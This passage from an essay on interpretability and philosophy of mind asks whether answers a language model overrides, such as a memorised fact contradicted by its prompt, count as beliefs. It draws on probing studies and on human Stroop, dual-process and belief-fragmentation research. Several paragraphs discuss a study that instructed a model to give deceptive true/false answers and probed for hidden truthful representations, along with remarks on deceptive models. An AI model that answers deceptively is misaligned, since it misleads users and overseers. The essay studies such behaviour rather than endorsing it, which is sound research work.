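The other reason is that a losing answer, even a concealed one, can be about a supposition rather than the world. In this prompt, unlike the iPhone one, the remembered answer wins and the answer in the text loses. A probe can read "Yes" from the model's activations, but nobody would say the model secretly believes that smoking prevents lung cancer. At most, it has worked out what is true in the story. A high probe score doesn't distinguish that from a belief about the world.

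### Whose knowledge does the probe read?

If a probe on a model's activations can predict whether the model will answer correctly, the model may have some private sense of what it knows. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes on the activations of other models reading the same question. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own do, the probe may just be detecting hard questions.

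The outside probes did about as well as the model's own probe in two of three models on factual questions and in all three on mathematics. However, the models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a signal that predicts Llama's success also predicts Qwen's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In this subset, a model's own activations gave a small advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The factual advantage grew towards the later layers, as it would if it came from each model's own retrieval of facts.

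This result makes a probe's success weaker evidence of something special about the model under study. It doesn't show that the models lack the beliefs in question. If two people both believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a scan of one person's brain might predict the other's answers.

### Information that the model may not use

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer. The network processes the present question without access to the next one, so carrying details that the present question doesn't need can be useful.

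Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that accept images whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Probes could recover details the question didn't mention, including the sphere's material and the colours and number of the objects around it. The highest output scores also revealed some of these details. So a fact can be visible in the output scores without being a rival answer to the question.

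A small artificial task shows the difference between decodable and used more directly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how deeply nested the current position was, but deleting that information hardly changed performance. Blocking the network's attention to the one bracket that needed closing next cut accuracy on distant pairs by almost 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link cut it by about one. (Other interventions suggested that the depth information helps direct attention at an earlier step, so "unused" can depend on where a researcher makes the deletion.)

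Truth probes on larger models have the same problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to give deceptive True/False answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, to find out what a truth probe was detecting. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random features.

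So some of the features the probe used do affect the output. But removing the shared features mostly changed answers from True to False regardless of the facts (86 times, against 4 in the other direction, in a test on 800 statements), and accuracy didn't rise. Tiwari and colleagues had found a way to change the answer, but they had not uncovered a truthful answer behind the deceptive one.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In the study of medical hazards, the best method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. Perhaps the model didn't use what the probe read, or perhaps the researchers changed the activations in the wrong way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result in games with hidden information. Probes usually estimated the hidden facts, such as an opponent's card,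 more accurately than the models did in words, but shifting the activations towards a different estimate had only a weak effect on the models' moves. Sobotka and colleagues call these estimates "internal beliefs", a term from game theory, and note that they need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

### What it takes to show that a model holds an answer it didn't give

Suppose a model repeats a false statement from its prompt and gives "London" as the capital of Poland. To claim that the model held "Warsaw" all along, a researcher needs evidence from the forward pass that produced "London", and can't put "Warsaw" in the prompt for the model to recognise. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this kind. In one task, when the model output the wrong value, a probe on the final layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

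The probe must also identify "Warsaw" specifically, not just detect that "London" is wrong. The researcher should then check the output scores. If "Warsaw" is a strong second, or comes first after a correction applied equally to every question, the model may still hold the answer, but the answer isn't hidden. Nearly every model has stored this fact, so a probe on another model would probably find "Warsaw" too. Facts on which models differ would make a better test.

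The researcher must still show that the model uses the information. One test is to let the model continue after "London" and ask it which river runs through Poland's capital. The answer "the Vistula" would be some evidence, but the model might have retrieved Warsaw afresh for the new question. A stronger test would replace the part of the earlier activations that the probe decodes as "Warsaw" with the corresponding part for "Madrid". If the model then names Madrid's river, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the losing answer was available for further inference even though it never reached the output. If the model still names the Vistula, the probe may have found only a trace that the model doesn't use.

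## Do people believe the answers that lose in Stroop tasks and quick intuitions?

Psychologists have studied losing answers in people for almost a century, and unlike researchers who study language models, they can usually tell what their subjects believe. Someone who stumbles while naming a colour can say a moment later what colour it was, and would bet on it. Human cases can therefore help show which signs of a losing answer go with belief and which also occur without it.

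### Naming the ink

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) gave 100 students sheets of 100 colour words, each printed in a different colour from the one it named, such as "red" in blue ink. The students had to name the ink colours as quickly as possible and correct any mistakes. They took 110.3 seconds on average, compared with 63.3 seconds when the same colours appeared as solid squares. When 70 students read the words aloud and ignored the inks, the conflicting colours slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per hundred words compared with black print.

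Stroop attributed the difference to practice, since people read words far more often than they name colours. To test how lasting the interference was, he had 32 students practise naming the inks of conflicting words for eight days. Their average time for half a sheet fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds, but the words still interfered. The practice also made the inks interfere with reading. After it, the students took 34.8 seconds to read half a sheet of words in conflicting inks, but 22.0 seconds the next day.

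Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, reproduced the basic Stroop effect with a small neural network. It has one pathway for ink colours and another for words, and both feed the same two output units, "red" and "green". They trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours, which gave the word pathway stronger connections. The training never included a word and a colour together.

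Attention enters the network as an extra input. Each pathway has a middle layer of units that add up their inputs and pass the total $x$ through the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. These units start with a handicap of about −4, and an instruction such as "name the colour" cancels the handicap in the relevant pathway. After training, the input for a word added 2.63 to its middle unit and the input for an ink colour added 2.20, so the units settle at these levels:

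| Input | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Word | $\sigma(2.63) \approx 0.93$ | $\sigma(2.63 - 4) \approx 0.20$ |
| Ink colour | $\sigma(2.20) \approx 0.90$ | $\sigma(2.20 - 4) \approx 0.14$ |

Suppose the task is to name the ink colour, and the word RED appears in green. The colour pathway's unit for green reaches 0.90, and the network answers "green". But the word pathway's unit for "red" still reaches 0.20, and its connections to the output are stronger than the colour pathway's. This delays the answer without changing it, because "green" takes longer to build up the lead it needs. When the task is to read the word, the unit for the ink colour reaches only 0.14 and its connections to the output are weaker, so it hardly slows the response.

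This explanation has an advantage over the simpler idea that words interfere because people process them faster than colours. If speed were all that mattered, a colour shown early enough before a word should interfere with reading it. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment that showed the colour 400 milliseconds before the word, and the colour still didn't interfere.

This closely resembles the iPhone prompt. In both, two pathways of unequal trained strength add to the same totals, the context helps determine which one wins, and the losing pathway still affects the result. But Cohen and colleagues built the two pathways separately and set the effect of attention by hand. In a language model, training produces everything at once, and the pathways are less clearly separate. The losing pathway also slows people down, typically by about a tenth of a second per word in the experiments that Cohen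 and colleagues review. A language model's forward pass runs through the same number of layers whether or not there is a conflict, so the losing pathway's effect appears in the probabilities instead, like the invented 12% for "Apple".

Language models also make many more Stroop errors than people do. *CogBattery* (2026) compares people and models on text versions of psychological tests. When word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of the conflicting items, compared with 4.2% for people. The gap was only about 9 percentage points for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

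### One near miss, two true beliefs

A woman naming the ink color of the word RED, printed in green, might get as far as "r–" before she says "green". It would be odd to conclude that she briefly believed the ink was red. If asked to sort the card, she would put it with the green ones, and if asked what went wrong, she would blame the word. She also correctly believes that the word is "red", but this doesn't conflict with her belief that the ink is green, because the two beliefs are about different things. Her two responses compete because she can only say one thing at a time.

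An experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar, which Cohen and colleagues describe, makes the same point with a strong losing response that practice alone produced. People learned to call arbitrary shapes by colour names, whatever the colour of the ink. The shapes' names had no effect on naming the inks after one day, but interfered strongly after 20 days of practice. By then, someone naming the ink of a "green" shape printed in red had to overcome a pull towards "green", although nothing in front of them was green and they knew that the name was arbitrary.

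So if a pathway promoted "Apple" and lost, that is not by itself a reason to think the model believes Apple developed the iPhone, and it is not much of a reason to deny it either. "Apple" may answer the question of who developed the iPhone, while "Google" answers the question of what the text says about it. The woman naming ink colors correctly believes that the word is "red", even though her task is to name the ink. Similarly, the model could believe that Apple developed the iPhone while completing the text with "Google".

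Experiments on models sometimes leave the question open. For example, *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models with the question "What color is the word in this image?", which can mean the colour of the ink or the colour that the word names. In Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, interference persisted across two wordings of the prompt, but its size depended on how specific the wording was. Some of the apparent competition between answers may therefore come from the model interpreting the question differently.

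### Sloman's criterion

Quick intuitions are better candidates for losing beliefs, because an intuition and a considered judgement can be about the same thing. Dual-process theories explain conflicts between the two by dividing reasoning into fast, intuitive processes (Type 1) and slow, deliberate ones (Type 2). Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend such a theory, trace the modern versions to the 1970s.

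In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), the psychologist Steven Sloman offered a test for two systems, an associative one that works by similarity and another that follows rules. His main evidence was *simultaneous contradictory belief*, in which a person accepts one answer but still finds an incompatible answer convincing. On his account, the rule-based system can suppress the associative one but can't fully inhibit it.

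The best-known example is the Linda problem. Participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% pick the second. But if 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers, so the second can't be more probable than the first. People who accept this argument often report that the second option still feels right.

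Sloman compared the Linda problem with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. He asked five colleagues whether the problem was more like that illusion or the Necker cube, a drawing that can look like a cube seen from either of two angles, but only one at a time. All five chose the Müller-Lyer illusion. Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, objects that theorists reporting on their own experience aren't naive subjects, and that evidence from behaviour would be better.

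Sloman also used "belief" for any "propensity, feeling, or conviction that a response is appropriate", even one too weak to act on. On this definition the near miss "red" is arguably a belief, and so is any answer that a pathway in a language model promotes. The definition alone would then settle the dispute about losing answers. Mugg accepts it for the sake of argument and still finds no evidence that people hold the two answers at the same time.

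One of Sloman's later experiments shows why this is hard to establish. He told participants that every piece of electronic equipment has some made-up property and asked how probable it was that every kitchen appliance has it. They gave an average probability of 0.76, although the answer should be 1 if all kitchen appliances are electronic. Afterwards they agreed that there was a good reason to say 1 but also thought their own answers sensible. Mugg suggests that they were just unsure whether every kitchen appliance is electronic, since a manual egg beater isn't. (That can't be the whole story for people who had said all kitchen appliances are electronic, as those behind the 0.76 had, unless they were less certain than they sounded.)

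*How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* (Gigerenzer and Regier, 1996) cites estimates that 30–40% of participants in the Linda problem take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she isn't active in the feminist movement. On that reading, "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" can be the more probable option. Someone who finds both answers compelling may therefore be switching between two interpretations and, as in the Stroop task, hold two compatible beliefs about two different questions.

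Mugg proposes an experiment to decide whether a rejected answer persists after a person accepts the correct one. If it does, the person must keep suppressing it, which should use up mental resources. People who have changed their minds should then have fewer resources left than people who stuck with the wrong answer. However, a positive result would be hard to interpret, because changing one's mind may be tiring even if the old answer disappears.

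### Does it matter how many systems there are?

Critics of dual-process theory doubt that reasoning divides into two kinds. Gigerenzer and Regier argue that Sloman merges several distinctions that don't coincide. For example, the rule-based system is supposed to work in sequences of steps, but the rule-based answer to the Linda problem takes a single application of one rule. Cohen and colleagues' network has two pathways that work the same way and differ only in strength, yet one behaves as if it were automatic and the other as if it needed control.

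Evans and Stanovich reply that critics have mistaken typical features for defining ones. They define a Type 2 process as one that needs working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Such processes are usually slower, but a fast one doesn't refute the theory.

This reply may rescue dual-process theory, but someone who thinks losing answers are beliefs doesn't need it. Mugg assumes that one reasoning system can't produce contradictory outputs from one input, and that a real case of simultaneous contradictory belief would therefore prove there are at least two systems. Cohen and colleagues' network gives a single response to each input, but its two pathways support incompatible responses before it settles on one. This kind of conflict is possible in one system or two, and in either case someone still has to show that the losing pathway's answer is a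 belief.

### Wrong answers that people half doubt

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10 cents, and many give that answer. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

The psychologist Wim De Neys and others have looked for signs that the correct answer competed and lost in people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem. They compared the problem with an easy version in which the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball, so 10 cents is correct. People who answer "10 cents" to both versions tend to be less confident in the hard one, so they seem to register that something is wrong with their answer.

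In a related type of problem, a description and the statistics point to different answers. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 people at an event are professional boxers and the other 995 are IT technicians. Someone picks a person at random and describes them in a way that fits a boxer better. "Boxer" is the better guess only if the description is more than 199 times as likely to fit a boxer as a technician. Again, people who go with the description often show signs of conflict that are absent when the description and the numbers agree.

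However, doubting an answer is much less than believing its rival. A person can feel uneasy about "10 cents" without having "5 cents" anywhere in mind. The same goes for the truth-sensitive attention heads that Pandey found in language models. The boxer problem is slightly better evidence because it has only two options, so doubt about one at least indirectly supports the other.

De Neys also argues that the logical answer is often intuitive. In some experiments, people give a quick first answer and then a second after thinking it over, and many of those whose second answer is right had already given the right answer first. In his revised theory, the outcome depends on the relative strengths of competing intuitions. This brings dual-process theory close to Cohen and colleagues' account of the Stroop task, and to the view of a language model in which the stronger of two pathways determines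 the output.

Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues modelled a reasoning task on Stroop's in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018). Participants had to judge one aspect of a problem, such as whether a conclusion followed logically, and ignore another, such as whether it was believable. For people with high cognitive capacity, logic interfered when they were supposed to judge by believability. So either response can interfere with the other, depending on which is stronger in that person.

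The design has the same limit as the original Stroop task, though. Whether a conclusion is believable and whether it follows from the premises are different questions, so a person can find it implausible and see that it follows without contradiction.

### The theories people gave up at school

In people, the best candidates for losing answers that are also beliefs are ideas they once plainly held. Young children, for example, watch the sun cross the sky and conclude that it goes round the earth, then learn otherwise at school. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked what happens to the original theory when someone replaces it with a scientific one.

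Scientific American described an experiment in which 150 college students judged 200 scientific statements as quickly as possible. Science and naive intuition agreed on some statements and conflicted on others. For example, "the moon revolves around the earth" and "the earth revolves around the sun" have the same form and are both true, but only the second goes against what people see. Across many areas of science, students were slower and less accurate on statements where science and intuition conflicted.

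Shtulman and Valcarcel reported this in a 2012 paper titled "Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions." In Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*, Shtulman describes scientific knowledge as masking those intuitions.

Later experiments have found the same pattern. Shtulman and a colleague compared 104 younger adults, whose average age was about 20, with 48 older adults, who averaged 65. Naive theories still interfered with the older adults' answers, more than four decades after they had learned the science. Other researchers found that adults, who know that wood floats and lead sinks, take longer to choose the wooden ball when it is large and the lead ball is small. Under time pressure, some adults revert to childhood errors such as denying that plants are alive.

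An adult who hesitates over "the earth revolves around the sun" may still believe, in some way, that the sun goes round the earth. The case for this is stronger than in the Stroop task, because the two answers concern the same proposition, the person once believed the losing one, and it sometimes wins under pressure. A representationalist could argue that the old theory is still in the head but has lost most of its influence.

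But the delay may arise because the sun still looks to adults as if it moves, and they still talk about sunrise. Each look at the sky could produce the response afresh, without any stored theory, just as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal each time. The same could be true of an overwritten answer in a language model. A dispositionalist would add that the slower button press is a small exception, because these adults rely on the scientific theory in nearly every other relevant situation. They give it in exams, teach it to their children and would bet heavily on it. Some philosophers use a separate term, *alief*, for an automatic response that runs against what a person believes.

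People can hold two contradictory beliefs for a long time without noticing, as Sommer and Lombrozo show in *Do Whales Have Hair?*. Their method is stricter than any used in the experiments on intuition. They required that the same person give inconsistent answers without learning anything in between, that the answers not be guesses, and that the person acknowledge the inconsistency. They asked 500 adults sets of related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. When the particular question came first, 20.5% gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% when the general principle came first.

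Participants then saw all their answers together and could change them. Those with inconsistent answers were much more likely to make changes, and about 70% of everyone who made changes moved towards consistency. Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that such inconsistencies survive because the person hasn't considered the relevant beliefs together. Their cases are quite unlike the Stroop task or the iPhone prompt, where both responses are active at once and one loses. People tend to correct the belief about whales when they consider the facts together, but in the Stroop task they still feel the pull towards "red" however long they look at the ink and the word.

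### Which signs point to belief?

Two signs that a person believes a losing answer are weak on their own, because the answer "red" in a Stroop task has both, even though the person naming the ink color doesn't believe the ink is red. The first sign is persistence. A naive theory can still interfere after forty years, but the words in Stroop's experiment also kept interfering after eight days of practice at naming the ink colors.

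This kind of persistence is common in language models. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, brought the memorised capitals back by giving the prompt a new ending. Whether a losing answer persists within a single forward pass is a separate question, and results differ between experiments.

The second weak sign is that the losing answer returns when people are short of time or attention. *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, an experiment by De Neys, gave people logic problems while a second task occupied their working memory. The second task made their reasoning worse only when logic conflicted with the believability of the conclusion, and they then fell back on the believable answer. But load should favour whichever response takes less effort, which could be a belief or a habit. Someone naming ink colours would probably also read out the word "red" more often when distracted.

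The closest parallel to this in experiments on models is Halawi and colleagues' finding that stopping GPT-J's computation early recovered some correct answers. The comparison with people is loose because the full network never has to answer from its middle layers. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found lower accuracy on conflicting image-text pairs in every model it tested, and argues that more computation can also help by resolving such conflicts.

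A losing answer is a stronger candidate for a suppressed belief if it is about the same proposition as the winning answer. The old theory of the sun meets this condition, but the ink namer's "red" does not. In the experiments on models, Yu and colleagues' questions about capital cities come closer to meeting it than the iPhone prompt does, because they ask for a country's capital outright instead of opening with "Redefine". Even then, a model that has just read that London is the capital of Poland might be answering according to the text rather than about the real world.

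The most telling sign that someone believes a losing answer is its effect on something other than the answer they give. If a man says that the shop is closed and then sets off there to buy milk, going there is far better evidence of what he believes than a pause before he spoke would be. Most of the human evidence consists of slower responses and lower confidence, which occur within the task in which the answer lost. To show that an adult still believes the sun goes round the earth, a psychologist would need to find the old theory guiding a prediction or a plan.

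Sobotka and colleagues tested for such an effect by shifting models' estimates of hidden facts in games, and the models' moves changed only a little. Those estimates weren't strictly losing answers, since no competing pathway had overridden them, but an estimate that barely affects the next move does little of what a belief does.

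## Does having the answer stored and active make it a belief?

People sometimes reason from a claim they know someone has withdrawn. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) describes a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the sixth withdrew this. After a ten-minute distraction, participants answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Of those who had seen the correction, 90% still referred to the paint or gas (one wrote that "oil fires are hard to put out"), though more than 90% remembered the correction when asked about corrections.

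Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the report and its correction, and that the question determined which belief they used. The rejected claim shaped people's answers to other questions, rather than only slowing them down as in the Stroop task. A more modest explanation is that the correction left people with no other cause to mention. But if Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, a language model could output "Google" and still believe that Apple developed the iPhone.

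### Separate stores of belief

As representationalists, Bendaña and Mandelbaum take beliefs to be stored representations that can be true or false, can be caused by perception, and can take part in inference. They propose that a person's beliefs are held in many separate stores, or fragments, rather than in a single web where every change spreads to the rest. Two contradictory beliefs in one fragment trigger revision, but contradictory beliefs in different fragments can coexist. People normally update one fragment at a time, and their surroundings largely determine which one they draw on. For example, a dog that has learned in one room that a bell means food can unlearn this in a second room, then salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first.

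This is the strongest argument for calling the stored answer a belief. A model's weights store the link between Poland and Warsaw, and a prompt that calls London the capital of Poland doesn't change them. The model's answer depends on which information the prompt leads it to use. The output "London" therefore shows which information produced this one answer. It is no more evidence against a belief that Warsaw is the capital than the answer "burning paint" was against a belief in the correction.

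In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan uses examples of behaviour to argue that belief is fragmented. When someone asks Lucille the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she says she doesn't know. When they ask whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." No single degree of confidence that the child's name is Gretl explains both answers. Egan suggests thinking of belief as an atlas from which a person uses different maps for different purposes. Gekhman and colleagues' models are a bit like Lucille in that they seemed to recognise some answers they never produced.

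But Lucille can't recall the name when she says she doesn't know it, whereas in the iPhone prompt "Apple" and "Google" are both active in the same forward pass. If the two pathways belong to one fragment, Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory predicts revision. Egan does allow different beliefs to guide someone at the same time. His example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is a chess player who plays shrewdly while sincerely giving his friends terrible advice. However, the player's beliefs guide two separate activities, while both answers in a forward pass contribute to a single set of scores.

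### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that fragments merely redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. For example, the rule that people act on a belief whenever its fragment is active is true by definition if "active" just means that the belief is guiding behaviour.

The weaker rule that people act on a belief in *some* circumstances isn't trivial, but it also holds for states that aren't beliefs. Norby borrows another example from Stalnaker, in which someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows the tooth isn't gold, so she doesn't believe the description, but she accepts it for the moment to keep the conversation moving.

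A model that completes the iPhone prompt with "Google" may likewise be going along with the word "Redefine". If so, "Google" isn't a belief that competes with "Apple", which supports the belief reading. But if acting as though something were true in some circumstances isn't enough for belief, then answering "Apple" to one plain prompt isn't enough either.

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) reply to the charge of triviality. They describe a person's mind with an *access table*, which lists the information available to that person in each kind of situation. The table explains behaviour by showing that it follows a pattern, as long as the situations aren't too narrowly defined.

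Fouilhé and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B show how this could go wrong for a language model. The model gave the memorised capital almost always or never, depending on the wording. A table with a row for each wording would only list the model's outputs. A row for "prompts that treat the answer as common knowledge" would be better, because it would predict the answers to prompts nobody has tried.

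Another reply, from Bendaña and Mandelbaum, ties fragments to how a mind stores information. Norby doubts that this works for people, because a cue can bring up one memory and not another even when both belong to the same memory system. With language models, researchers can at least detect that an answer is active without waiting for the output. The rule that a model acts on whatever is active is then no longer trivial. But it is false in the cases at issue here, because the recall pathway was active and still lost. Norby mentions similar findings in people, who may not use knowledge even when it is activated. Murez (2021) describes this kind of dilemma in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, where fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

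The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that different behaviour in different contexts is evidence of fragmentation only if a change of belief can't explain it. This matters for language models because the prompt might change what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models do update their beliefs during a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed. A model told that London is the capital of Poland might therefore come to believe it. But fragmentation better explains why Qwen3-14B returned to the memorised capital, because the false statement was still in the prompt.

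### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They are looking for an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false, which the model then combines with other information to produce its output. "Apple" isn't such a mark, so to apply the standards to the iPhone prompt, we have to ask whether the recall pathway's support for "Apple" works like a tag on the sentence "Apple developed the iPhone".

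*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model ought to know, so that true beliefs help explain why the model performs well. "Apple" is correct, but Ortu and colleagues selected facts that the model completed correctly, so their prompts can't test how accurate recall is in general. Accuracy is also weak evidence by itself. When Herrmann and Levinstein retested earlier truth probes on sets of sentences that included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

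*Coherence* requires the representation to survive rewording and to reverse when the sentence is negated. The recall pathway should favour "Apple" after "The company behind the iPhone is" but not after "The iPhone was not developed by". If it favours "Apple" after both, it may have stored only an association between two names. Ortu and colleagues' prompts don't test this, because each one repeats its sentence word for word. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a "reversal curse", in which models that can handle "A is B" fail with "B is A", and this gives some reason to doubt that the representation is coherent.

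*Uniformity* requires the same representation to work across subjects. Here the recall pathway does worse, at least if it consists of particular attention heads. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the head that favoured memorised capitals didn't carry over to a wider range of topics. But Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard largely because a uniform representation is more useful to researchers. They accept that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. So a lack of uniformity makes a model's beliefs harder to read, but it is only weak evidence that the model has none.

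*Use* is the hardest standard to apply. Herrmann and Levinstein require the model to use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output probabilities or its text. The losing answer affects the probabilities. With the invented figures for the iPhone prompt, a program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities outputs "Apple" in roughly one run out of eight, almost entirely because of the recall pathway.

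However, affecting the scores can't be enough to make a stored answer a belief, because every component that changes a logit does that. For example, GPT-2's copy-suppression heads lower the score of a repeated word whether or not that word is correct.

Requiring an answer to decide the output would be too strict, because a model can use one answer as a belief even when another determines the next token. A liar, for example, doesn't say what he believes, but his beliefs help him choose which lie to tell. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as a truthful one, although the two would behave very differently.

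Another of their examples suggests a better test. A model is advising someone who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper. The altered representation has combined with the facts about the rain and the person's wishes to produce different advice.

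The equivalent test for a losing answer is to replace "Warsaw" with "Madrid" in the activations and see whether the model then names Madrid's river. The experiments on competing pathways measured the next token, so they show an effect on the scores but don't show that the model uses a losing answer to work out another fact.

### Measuring "competing beliefs"

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues call the rival representations beliefs in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They tested Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often preceded by a false claim that it is New York. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges inside the model in response to the input, so "Paris" and "New York" count as competing beliefs. They measure how strongly each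 concept is present during the reasoning the model writes before its final answer.

To do this, they take the activations at one position and one layer and insert them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". Then they let the model continue. They repeat this with several insertion points, and if "Paris" appears in any of the resulting texts, that position and layer score 1 for Paris. Otherwise they score 0. The *belief dominance* of an answer $b$ over a stretch of generated text $g$ is the average score:

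$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here $|g|$ is the number of positions, $L$ is the number of layers, $h_i^\ell$ stands for the activations at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\psi$ is the score of 0 or 1. Suppose there are four positions and five layers, which makes 20 scores. If "Paris" gets a 1 in 12 places and "New York" in 7, their dominance is 0.60 and 0.35, and the difference is 0.25 in favour of Paris. (In practice, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used only a range of middle and upper layers and left out positions where neither answer appeared.)

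These are the median differences for factual questions, where a positive number favours the remembered answer:

| Prompt | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the rival neutrally ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| States the rival as the answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| States the rival, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
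| States the rival, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The difference also tended to favour whichever answer the models chose, whether the remembered one or the rival.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested for a causal effect. They took activations from which they could decode the answer the model hadn't chosen, and added them at intervals while the model was reasoning. They report success rates from 66.7% to 85.4%, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were boosting. They counted an intervention as a success if the gap between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction by any amount, even if the model didn't change its answer, so chance is 50%.

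This is good evidence that the representations affect the scores. The model was still writing its reasoning during the intervention, so the added content might also have influenced the steps leading to the answer. That would be closer to how we expect a belief to be used. But the added content might only have made the model write "Paris" more often and then follow its own text.

### From "Paris" to "Paris is the capital of France"

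A belief has to be something that can be true or false, which the word "Paris" alone is not. If a researcher decodes "Paris" from a model's activations, the model might be representing that Paris is the capital of France, that the user has overlooked Paris, or only that Paris is a city someone might name. Averaging over many positions reduces the effect of passing mentions, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intended, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. A detective who spends an hour explaining why the butler is innocent thinks about the butler throughout without believing that he is guilty.

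In their own results, merely mentioning a rival answer reduced the remembered answer's lead. The lead fell from 0.45 to 0.34 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.49 in Llama after neutral statements such as "New York is a city", which give no reason to think New York is the capital of France. Stating that New York is the capital had a much larger effect, so the measure responds to more than mention. But that statement also makes New York a serious candidate, and a model would presumably represent a serious candidate more strongly whether or not it believed that candidate was correct.

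The effect of instructions is harder to reconcile with belief. The median shifted from −0.01 when Gemma was instructed to trust its own knowledge to −0.49 when it was instructed to treat the user as authoritative. An instruction to defer to someone provides little evidence about what the capital of France is. A person can follow such an instruction without changing her mind, just as the listener in Norby's example can talk about a gold tooth without believing that it's gold.

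Another of their tasks has the same problem. The model reads "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen" and has to say what "it" refers to. They treat "flower" and "bee" as the competing beliefs, but nobody could understand the sentence without representing both.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a case where researchers decoded something closer to a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. A probe could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change a square's colour, the model's predictions about legal moves changed to match. To get similar evidence about France, a researcher would need to decode which city the model represents *as the capital*.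 Swapping that city for another should change the model's answers about where the French parliament meets, but not its answers about the Eiffel Tower.

### Too many beliefs

Counting every active content that pushes on the output as a belief would give a model too many beliefs. In the iPhone prompt, the model would believe both that Apple developed the iPhone and that Google did. It would also believe that Microsoft did if anything in the network had raised the score for "Microsoft". A model writing a story would believe every continuation it considered but didn't write. This theory can't explain what is special about "Apple". It would also make almost any answer dishonest, because some active alternative would nearly always contradict the answer.

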